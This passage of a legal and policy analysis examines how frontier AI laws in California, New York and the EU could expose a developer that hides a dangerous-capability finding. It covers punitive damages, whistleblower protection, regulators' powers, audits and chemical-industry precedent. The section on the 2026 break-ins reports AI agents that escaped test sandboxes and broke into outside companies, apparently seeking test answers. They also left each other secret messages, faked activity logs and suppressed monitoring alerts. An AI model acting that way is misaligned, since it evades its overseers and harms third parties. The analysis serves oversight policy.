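A developer that knew of the danger can also face punitive damages, which punish the defendant beyond compensating the victim. California allows them on clear and convincing evidence of malice, which includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or senior manager generally must have been involved in the conduct or approved it. Suppose a hospital chain lost $50 million in an attack and proved that Alder's leaders had known what the model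 could do. Punitive damages of four times the loss would add $200 million.

### A written finding as evidence

The minutes of Alder's safety committee could defeat its claim of good faith, help investors prove intent, and support punitive damages. The law thus penalises Alder for concealing the finding, because the same false report would be much easier to defend if Alder had never made it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* already relies on OpenAI's alleged knowledge in this way, accusing it of testing models "it knew to be dangerous".

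An honest disclosure can also become evidence against the company that makes it. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the insurance industry could cover. The warning reduced Anthropic's legal exposure to investors, but within days four nonprofits quoted it in a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the companies' own statements to argue that they know they cannot reliably control their systems.

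A cautious lawyer might therefore advise staff to discuss alarming results by phone. Suppose one of Cedar's testers had emailed a colleague that the model would probably get in with better tools. The email would be useful safety advice, but it could also defeat Cedar's claim that its conclusion was reasonable. Cedar might instead have its lawyers commission the tests, hoping legal privilege would keep the results out of court. Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts.

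The state laws do little to ease this worry. No clause in SB 53 would stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy of an internal-use summary. American courts generally bar plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. That rule does not protect a finding made before anyone is hurt.

Not writing findings down has risks too. A company can be negligent if it should have known about a danger, even if it did not. It also needs records to write its transparency report and to show that it reasonably concluded a model lacked a dangerous capability. Companies are therefore more likely to keep selective records than none, with staff documenting reassuring tests thoroughly and discussing worrying ones in person. A framework that requires testers to record every result would make this harder, because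 omitting one would itself be a violation.

### Protection for employees who report

In California, any employee who learned of Alder's false report could take it to a government agency or to a manager with authority over them. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of law, even if they turn out to be wrong. SB 53 made misleading statements about frontier AI frameworks violations that employees can report, which LawAI considers the main achievement of the act's whistleblower provisions.

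SB 53 adds protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but only for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. If Alder had kept its model in-house and its framework had promised no safeguards, a member of the testing team could report the danger with this protection, but a salesperson who saw the same results probably could not.

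A large frontier developer must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on its investigation, and share their reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. This makes it harder for leaders to claim later that nobody told them, which matters for punitive damages. But an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, and needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI points out that someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

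Critics mostly object to how few people the law covers. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, for the San Francisco Public Press, that early drafts protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The final law leaves out those three groups and the staff of outside evaluation companies, who may be the only people outside the developer to have seen a dangerous result.

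LawAI adds that employees may find it hard to judge whether a danger is large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. Even in an emergency, SB 53 does not expressly protect someone who goes to the press.

The narrow definition should produce better-informed reports, because people who work on safety incidents are well placed to judge a danger. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that existing whistleblower law was enough, and that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. Their objection has some force for speculative dangers, but it is weaker for a threshold finding, because the company has already reached a conclusion under its own definition.

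Under SB 53, once an employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can seek an injunction and legal fees, but the state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the statute for not providing compensatory or punitive damages. LawAI expects that an employee could still recover damages in a retaliation suit, and SB 53 preserves remedies under other state laws.

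Much will depend on how the attorney general handles reports. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite research that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. They note that the attorney general's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert. But the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, so an employee might take a considerable personal risk without changing anything.

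New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, although an earlier version did. Cooley attributes their removal to the March 2026 amendments, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* dates it earlier. The omission matters less because New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to LawAI, the New York law covers contractors and protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even when only one person is in danger. A contractor who tests models in New York may have better protection than one who does the same work in California.

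The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act and covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation, which LawAI considers important because spouses often both work in the industry. People who report must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they must be reporting a breach of EU law. In some cases, such as an imminent danger to the public, the directive also protects them if they go public. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers models that a company has not yet released. If so, an employee who reveals a hidden finding about such a model may have no breach to report.

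## How could a hidden finding come to light?

Fines and lawsuits deter a developer from hiding a threshold finding only if someone might discover it. Alder, the invented developer that falsely reported its model as below the cyber threshold, is hiding both that the model can break into a well-defended network and that its safety committee knew this. An outsider could establish the capability by testing the model, but could establish what the committee knew only from the company's records or staff. Without that evidence, Alder can claim that its false report was an honest mistake.

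| Who might discover it | Could they show the ability? | Could they show that Alder knew? | Could they examine a model Alder never releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Researchers and rivals** | Yes, if they get past the safeguards | No | No |
| **Outside evaluators with early access** | Yes | Only if Alder shares its records | Only if Alder agrees |
| **Government testing institutes** | Yes | Only if Alder shares its records | Only if Alder agrees |
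| **The EU's AI Office** | Yes, by testing or from documents | Yes, from documents | Disputed |
| **California's attorney general** | Yes, from documents | Yes, from documents | Yes |
| **Alder's own staff** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Retesting a released model

Once Alder sells its model, anyone can buy access and test it. The computing can be cheap. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the median cost was $168 a run. A rival developer has engineers who could do the work and a commercial reason to prove Alder wrong, though that reason also makes its results easier to dismiss.

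Safeguards make these tests less informative. If the model refuses hacking requests, or Alder suspends the accounts of people who keep making them, a tester learns very little about the model's hacking ability. The institute avoided this problem by testing with the safeguards off. Outsiders can do much the same when a developer publishes a model's weights, because they can train the model to stop refusing. A developer that hides a finding to avoid paying for safeguards leaves its model easier to test, so Alder runs a greater risk of exposure than a company that adds safeguards without telling anyone why.

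A successful retest would not prove that Alder lied. Suppose a university team gets the model to break into a similar network nine months after the model's release. Alder could reply that the team had better tools than its own testers, and Cedar, which honestly missed the same ability, would say the same. Alder might also have updated the model since its own tests. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the same input can produce different outputs depending on the model version, its settings or chance, so the team would need to record the version and repeat the test.

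The result would still hurt Alder's position by giving regulators a reason to investigate. Alder could also hardly claim that it was reasonable to keep repeating its statement in California or New York after seeing the team's evidence.

Nobody outside Alder can retest a model that it uses only internally, and outsiders may not know the model exists. They might learn of it only if something goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the European Parliament's Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

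### Testers with access before release

Outside evaluators can test a model before its public release, sometimes without its safeguards. What else they see depends on their agreement with the developer. An evaluator that received only Alder's model could discover the model's capabilities but not the safety committee's conclusions. METR could compare Anthropic's public claims with a confidential report because Anthropic allowed it to.

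The EU Code normally requires outside testing, but in California and New York Alder doesn't have to invite an outside evaluator unless it has promised to in its framework. If an evaluator disagrees with Alder's finding, SB 53 doesn't expressly require Alder to publish the disagreement, and a confidentiality agreement might stop the evaluator from publishing it.

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in uncovered a great deal, but it also shows how much an evaluator can depend on the company it is investigating, even when that company cooperates. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, the subject of the inquiry. There was far too much material for people to read, so METR relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages.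 A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

Unlike private evaluators, government institutes don't need a developer's business, and they can draw on official knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private company may not have. But most cannot compel a developer to cooperate. In an interview with Lawfare, Christina Knight counted ten AI safety institutes or similar offices around the world. She described them as scientific bodies and said only the EU's AI Office was also a regulator. Alder could therefore refuse to let the UK institute test its unreleased model.

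### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had three main investigative and corrective powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the documents a provider must keep and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

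Officials could therefore establish both facts Alder is hiding. If they asked for the date, method and highest score of every hacking test Alder has run on the model, Alder would have to produce the result or risk a fine for a misleading answer. The AI Office could run its own test if the answer looked wrong.

Officials still need to know what to ask and whom to suspect. One source of leads is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which The Next Web reports the EU set up in June 2026. The panel can issue an alert when a model presents a concrete risk at EU level, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to demand documents. The university team that retested Alder's model could take its results to the panel.

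The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

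Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as confirming that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the companies. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on a small Spanish technology site, put the number of recipients at more than 30. General questions to that many companies are more likely to reveal missing tests than hidden results. But they put each company's answers on record, so a later leak could show that an answer was false.

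On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews reported that by mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. These inquiries began with break-ins that were already public, but officials might still uncover an undisclosed finding if they ask what each company knew beforehand about its models' hacking ability.

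Stan described the evaluation power as covering models before their release. Whether that is correct depends on how the Act's disputed research exemption is interpreted. A developer that refused access to an unreleased model would probably ask the Court of Justice to settle the dispute.

### What California can demand

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the internal-use summaries, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand the tests behind them. If Alder wrote that its model posed little risk and the office asked for the evidence, Alder could decline.

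SB 53 gives the attorney general no special power to demand test records either, but California's Government Code already lets the heads of state departments subpoena documents and witnesses when they investigate possible violations of laws they enforce. The attorney general can use this power before filing a lawsuit, and needs to show only that the demand is specific enough and reasonably relevant to an authorised investigation. It should cover Alder's test logs and its safety committee's minutes, including records about a model it has never released. If Alder objected, a court would decide whether to enforce the subpoena.

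A lawsuit is another way to get documents, because each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in could give the state access to internal tests that OpenAI never published, though a protective order might keep them from the public.

Splitting these powers between different officials weakens California's arrangement. The emergency office reads the summaries but can't demand the tests, and the attorney general, who can, may never see the summaries. New York connects the two powers better because its regulator must consider passing summaries to the state attorney general, who has broad powers to subpoena evidence of repeated or persistent illegality in business.

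Under SB 53, members of the public can also report potential critical safety incidents to California's emergency office (Governor of California, 2025). The university team's test result would not qualify as such an incident, so the team would do better to write to the attorney general.

### What staff can reveal

An employee who worked on Alder's tests could reveal both facts at once, even about a model that no outsider has heard of. The risk to Alder grows with the number of people who know. If 20 employees know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting the finding in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. If only five know, it is about 10%. These figures assume that employees act independently, but they influence each other, so one report may prompt several more, or shared loyalty to the company may keep them all quiet.

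Alder could reduce the risk by telling fewer people, but this would weaken safety because the engineers who protect the model's weights or build its filters need to know what it can do.

The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, which 高 describes as a secure and confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. It also takes complaints from the public and from businesses that build products on the models. A tip is especially useful to a regulator that can demand documents, because an official who knows that Alder ran a hacking test on 10 February can ask for that test by date, and Alder can't plausibly claim to have overlooked it. An employee's risk in sending the tip depends on whistleblower laws, which protect far fewer people in California than in the EU.

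### Auditors who check the developer's work

All these routes depend on a lead, a leak or the developer's cooperation. Compulsory audits would bring in an outsider on a fixed schedule, even if no one suspected a problem.

California has started to prepare for audits without requiring them. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI models.

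Neither law changes what Alder must do after a finding. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Each organisation must report to the state every year on its methods and any changes in its funding, but it does not have to report which models it found dangerous. An early draft gave developers a strong reason to volunteer, because a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but does not decide it.

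Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's SB 53 but goes further by requiring a yearly audit of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists Illinois with California and New York as states that have enacted frontier AI laws. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the version of SB 315 that the legislature passed gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need. The auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and describe any material departure from it. The state's attorney general and its emergency agency can see the full report, while the public gets a summary.

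An Illinois auditor would have a good chance of catching Alder, whose committee minutes contradict its public statement, and of finding the test that Birch left out. Cedar would probably pass if it had done the limited testing that its framework promised. The audit makes a finding harder to hide, but the developer still sets the threshold and decides whether its model has reached it. An audit of records also gives a developer another reason not to create them. If the auditor could also run tests, a developer would lose some of the benefit of not testing for dangerous capabilities itself.

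California's legislature cut an audit requirement from SB 53. According to the committee, the attorney general would have received a yearly report on the audit. The attorney general could then have learned of problems without waiting for a tip.

In Congress, the Obernolte–Trahan draft would require federally licensed auditors to audit developers twice a year. They would assess whether a developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it, so they could criticise a threshold that was too lenient, which an auditor who checks only compliance cannot do.

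### Proposals to take the finding out of the developer's hands

On 18 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Newsom told California's Government Operations Agency to study whether verifiers should work on site at each large frontier developer, and whether they should check frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). He also asked whether more losses of control should count as critical safety incidents, and moved the deadline for SB 813's application criteria from January 2028 to May 2027.

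Two months later, the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommended a much larger change. According to the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and require outside testing of models throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

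This measure would do more than any other California has considered since SB 53 to make duties depend less on the developer's own finding. If the state wrote the cyber standard and an independent tester found that Alder's model had reached it, the duties could apply even if Alder disagreed. The measure would also cover internal models, because testing would start during training. Legislators would still have to decide whose conclusion prevails when the tester and the developer disagree, since the outside test would only be advisory if the developer could overrule it.

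Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes him saying that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

Anthropic had already called for something similar. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly committee that a qualified third party should test the largest models for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government should block those that fail. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would have evaluators publish whether they disagreed with a developer's main claims and whether the developer had redacted too much. Under that rule, an evaluator could have told the public about Alder's model without a leak.

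The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, which Ziosi helped to write, is more cautious. It would keep SB 53's basic design while California builds its capacity to check what companies disclose. Developers would still make the findings, but officials would be better able to challenge them. AEI also defends transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring someone independent to run whichever test is current.

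### Access, money, secrecy and expertise

Compulsory audits also have practical problems. An evaluator that relies on a company's invitation may soften its criticism in order to be invited back. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, but an auditor paid by the company may still soften its criticism in the hope of being hired again. SB 813 lets an auditor accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any single developer.

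Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. The $400,000 of credits in METR's inquiry is 0.08% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer. Ten such inquiries a year would take less than 1% of that revenue, before staff costs. Even one would be a heavy expense for a small nonprofit, so it matters who pays.

The need for secrecy is harder to deal with. An auditor with access to unreleased models and their test results is another target for thieves, and a detailed public report on a hacking test could help criminals. Anthropic would bar evaluators from copying or disclosing confidential information but leave them otherwise free to publish their concerns. Someone would then have to decide what is confidential, and a developer has an interest in defining it broadly.

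The biggest constraint on audits may be a shortage of people to do them. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But in a letter the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. They were opposing a bill, but some independent experts share the concern. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told reporters that the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time".

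The few people who have the expertise also move between companies, research groups and government. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group now works at Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves help the emergency office understand what it receives, but they make it harder to find auditors with no ties to the companies they would inspect. If California required audits in 2027, most of the first auditors would have to come from the small group already doing this work.

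## What does experience show about candour when reports have consequences?

As long as auditors are scarce, governments rely mostly on developers to report problems with their own models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and a lawsuit and investigations followed. Longer experience comes from American chemical companies, which since 1977 have had to report evidence that their products are dangerous, and from polluters who could get lower penalties by reporting their own violations.

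### The break-ins of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models began as a test of how well they could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting cyberattacks. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. According to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

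Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

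On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local (2026). Most kinds of critical safety incident require injuries or catastrophic damage, and nobody had reported either.

Snow's conclusion is more debatable for a model's deception of its developer, the one kind of incident that requires no injury. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. The state could still argue that the faked logs did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow may not have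 known about the logs, because METR published its findings about two weeks after he spoke. But the office defended the law's narrow scope to Mission Local even after the findings were published.

California's legislature deliberately narrowed the definition of an incident. A late amendment to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's law has the same definition, so a similar break-in in 2027 might go unreported there too.

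OpenAI's clearest duty to report probably came from the EU Code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches, although the AI Act's disputed research exemption might apply. The report would have gone to the AI Office, not the public. KQED found no law in force that required AI developers to disclose such events publicly.

### How voluntary were the disclosures?

OpenAI had little to gain from silence once Hugging Face had published its account, because investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI. But OpenAI still controlled much of what the public learned next. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research, which jointly investigated the break-in, could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards had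 worked or how well it had responded.

Other incidents became public slowly. In September Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures may count different things, but the gap suggests that the public had heard about only some of the incidents OpenAI knew of.

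Other developers' silence was not good evidence that their models had stayed contained. When KQED reported on the break-in in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta then disclosed an incident of its own, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered other companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

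In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Part of the reason may be that a company that has already disclosed its own incidents has less to lose from a reporting duty, which would also apply to competitors that have kept quiet.

### What the companies paid for

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the break-in and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. Neither claim requires the break-in to count as a critical safety incident under SB 53.

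Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total only $200,000, though it could count violations differently. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Those remedies could cost the company much more than the penalties.

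California's suit against OpenAI is mainly about the company's conduct. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also argues that OpenAI deceived the public by promising safety while removing protections during testing.

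OpenAI's candour gave the state some of its evidence. Boone notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. But without these disclosures, Bonta would still have had the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim had made public.

The state's complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. It also objected that the suit singled it out for something every major AI lab had experienced.

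Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins, but California left it out of this suit, so disclosure alone probably did not prompt the case. However, Anthropic disclosed fewer incidents, and Mission Local reported that about 700 agents had joined OpenAI's attack. California may have sued OpenAI because of its conduct, its answers to the subpoenas or both.

In Europe, the Commission's planned investigations covered both companies despite their partial candour. Both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin.

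The clearest sign that delay in reporting can hurt a developer comes from Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay probably explains some of the anger, though the government might have been just as angry about a breach of health data if it had heard the next day.

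City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that Pennsylvania had joined a coalition of 15 states demanding greater transparency from OpenAI.

These cases probably overstate the pressure on a developer to disclose a threshold finding. A break-in has a victim, who may detect it and make it public. When the imagined company's model broke into a simulated network on 10 February, nobody outside the company could have noticed. The company would face a similar risk that its disclosure would become evidence in a lawsuit, but much less risk that someone else would reveal the finding first.

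### Chemical companies' duty to report

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) is probably the closest American precedent for a duty to report one's own bad findings. A company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty does not apply if the company knows that the EPA already has the information.

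The duty to report begins before the company has decided for itself whether a risk exists. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that reportable information usually does not prove a risk, and even preliminary data can count. Some companies had found serious effects, such as tumours in laboratory animals, but discounted them after weighing all the evidence. EPA objected that they should have considered reporting such results immediately, without further evaluation. The same applied to serious effects of a chemical still under research, even if the company thought nobody was exposed to it.

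| | TSCA section 8(e) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the company reports** | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | Summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments |
| **When** | Immediately | Every three months by default for internal use; publicly when it releases a model |
| **Preliminary results** | Can be reportable by themselves | Reportable only as part of an assessment |
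| **Maximum penalty** | $25,000 a day in 1991 | $1 million per violation |

At 1991 rates, the maximum for one withheld chemical study passed $1 million after 40 days and reached about $9 million after a year.

A similar rule for AI would leave a developer much less room to avoid a finding. The imagined company would have to report soon after its model broke into the simulated network, even if its safety committee wanted another month of tests before deciding whether the model had reached the threshold. The rule would be harder to apply to a precautionary decision like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, because a developer may be unable to rule out a danger without having evidence that reasonably supports it.

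### The amnesty of 1991

Section 8(e) had been in force for 14 years when EPA discovered that many companies had not complied. Some told the agency that the size of its penalties discouraged companies from searching their files for old studies. They also accused EPA of changing its interpretation of the law, which EPA denied.

EPA responded with a one-time amnesty. A company had to sign up by 2 May 1991 and agree to search its files. It would then pay $15,000 for each late study about effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. In return, EPA gave up any further civil penalties under section 8(e) for the studies the company submitted. It kept the right to seek full penalties for a study that a company had wrongly decided not to submit, and warned that it would pursue companies that didn't join.

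In April 1991, after announcing the program, EPA changed its terms so that companies with many records could ask for more time, and encouraged them to send studies in stages (EPA 1991). More than 100 companies went on to hand over more than 10,000 studies.

The number of late studies is strong evidence that a legal duty alone had not made companies candid, but they had not necessarily hidden 10,000 serious dangers. A company reached the $1 million limit with 167 animal studies and could then add others for free, so it had a strong reason to include doubtful ones. Some companies may also have misunderstood what EPA wanted.

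The limit probably mattered because it let managers work out the worst possible penalty before they opened the files. EPA later made a similar arrangement with a single company, Hewlett-Packard. After a 1998 complaint, Hewlett-Packard paid $112,750 and agreed to audit its other facilities, with penalties for any violations it found limited to $600,000. The audit found enough violations that the company paid the full $600,000, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*.

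An amnesty could similarly lead AI developers to disclose threshold findings they had kept quiet. It would do less to encourage new tests, since the chemical companies mostly had to search their existing files. EPA's promise also covered only its own penalties. Under a similar amnesty, a developer that feared lawsuits from investors or victims would still have to worry that its disclosures could be used as evidence against it.

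### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, an industrial chemical, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. According to EPA, the company found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers in 1981 and learned that at least one of them had passed it to her fetus. By 1991 DuPont also knew that PFOA levels in local drinking water exceeded the company's own safety guideline. EPA alleged that DuPont had broken section 8(e) by failing to report what it knew.

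The 1991 result resembles a threshold finding, because DuPont found that the water exceeded a level the company had set for itself. Section 8(e) was already in force, and the amnesty was open that year. Yet EPA learned of much of the evidence only in 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a local farmer, sent the agency documents he had obtained by suing DuPont.

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a penalty of $10.25 million and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting that it had broken the law. EPA called the penalty its largest civil administrative penalty ever under a federal environmental law. But DuPont had sales of roughly $27 billion that year, so the whole settlement equalled about five hours of sales. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 injury claims from people who had lived near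 the plant. That was about 40 times the 2005 settlement.

The case supports two of the concerns about SB 53. A company may withhold its most damaging findings, despite a duty to report them, if it does not expect anyone to discover them, and private lawsuits may cost far more than the penalty for silence. However, the lawsuits against DuPont were over the harm PFOA had done, so they would have been a threat even if the company had reported promptly. An early report might have reduced the harm, but it would also have given the plaintiffs their evidence sooner.

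One case cannot show how often companies hide such results. Researchers know about DuPont's results because a farmer sued and his lawyer obtained the documents that revealed them.

### Reporting a study and reporting a judgement

Chemical evidence often comes as a distinct study. A laboratory gives rats a measured dose, counts the tumours and writes a report with a title and a date. EPA could therefore charge a fixed amount per study, and a lawyer could later show exactly when the company received the result.

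AI developers may run the same test thousands of times with different prompts and tools while the model is still changing. Requiring them to report every worrying run would overwhelm the regulator, but requiring them to report only final conclusions would let them delay reporting. A workable compromise might be to set a score in advance for each threshold and require a report the first time a model passes it. OpenAI already chooses scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, so such a rule would be practical, although developers could respond by choosing higher scores.

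Late reports are also less useful for AI than for chemicals. A chemical's effects do not change, so a cancer study from 1980 could still protect people in 1991. If an amnesty uncovered a five-year-old finding about an AI model, the company would probably have retired the model already, and competitors might be selling more dangerous ones. The finding could still help a regulator judge the company's honesty.

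AI would be easier to supervise in one respect, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, whereas EPA had to sort through thousands of studies from a large industry. Officials could read every report in full and notice when a leading developer had sent nothing.

### Lower penalties for companies that turn themselves in

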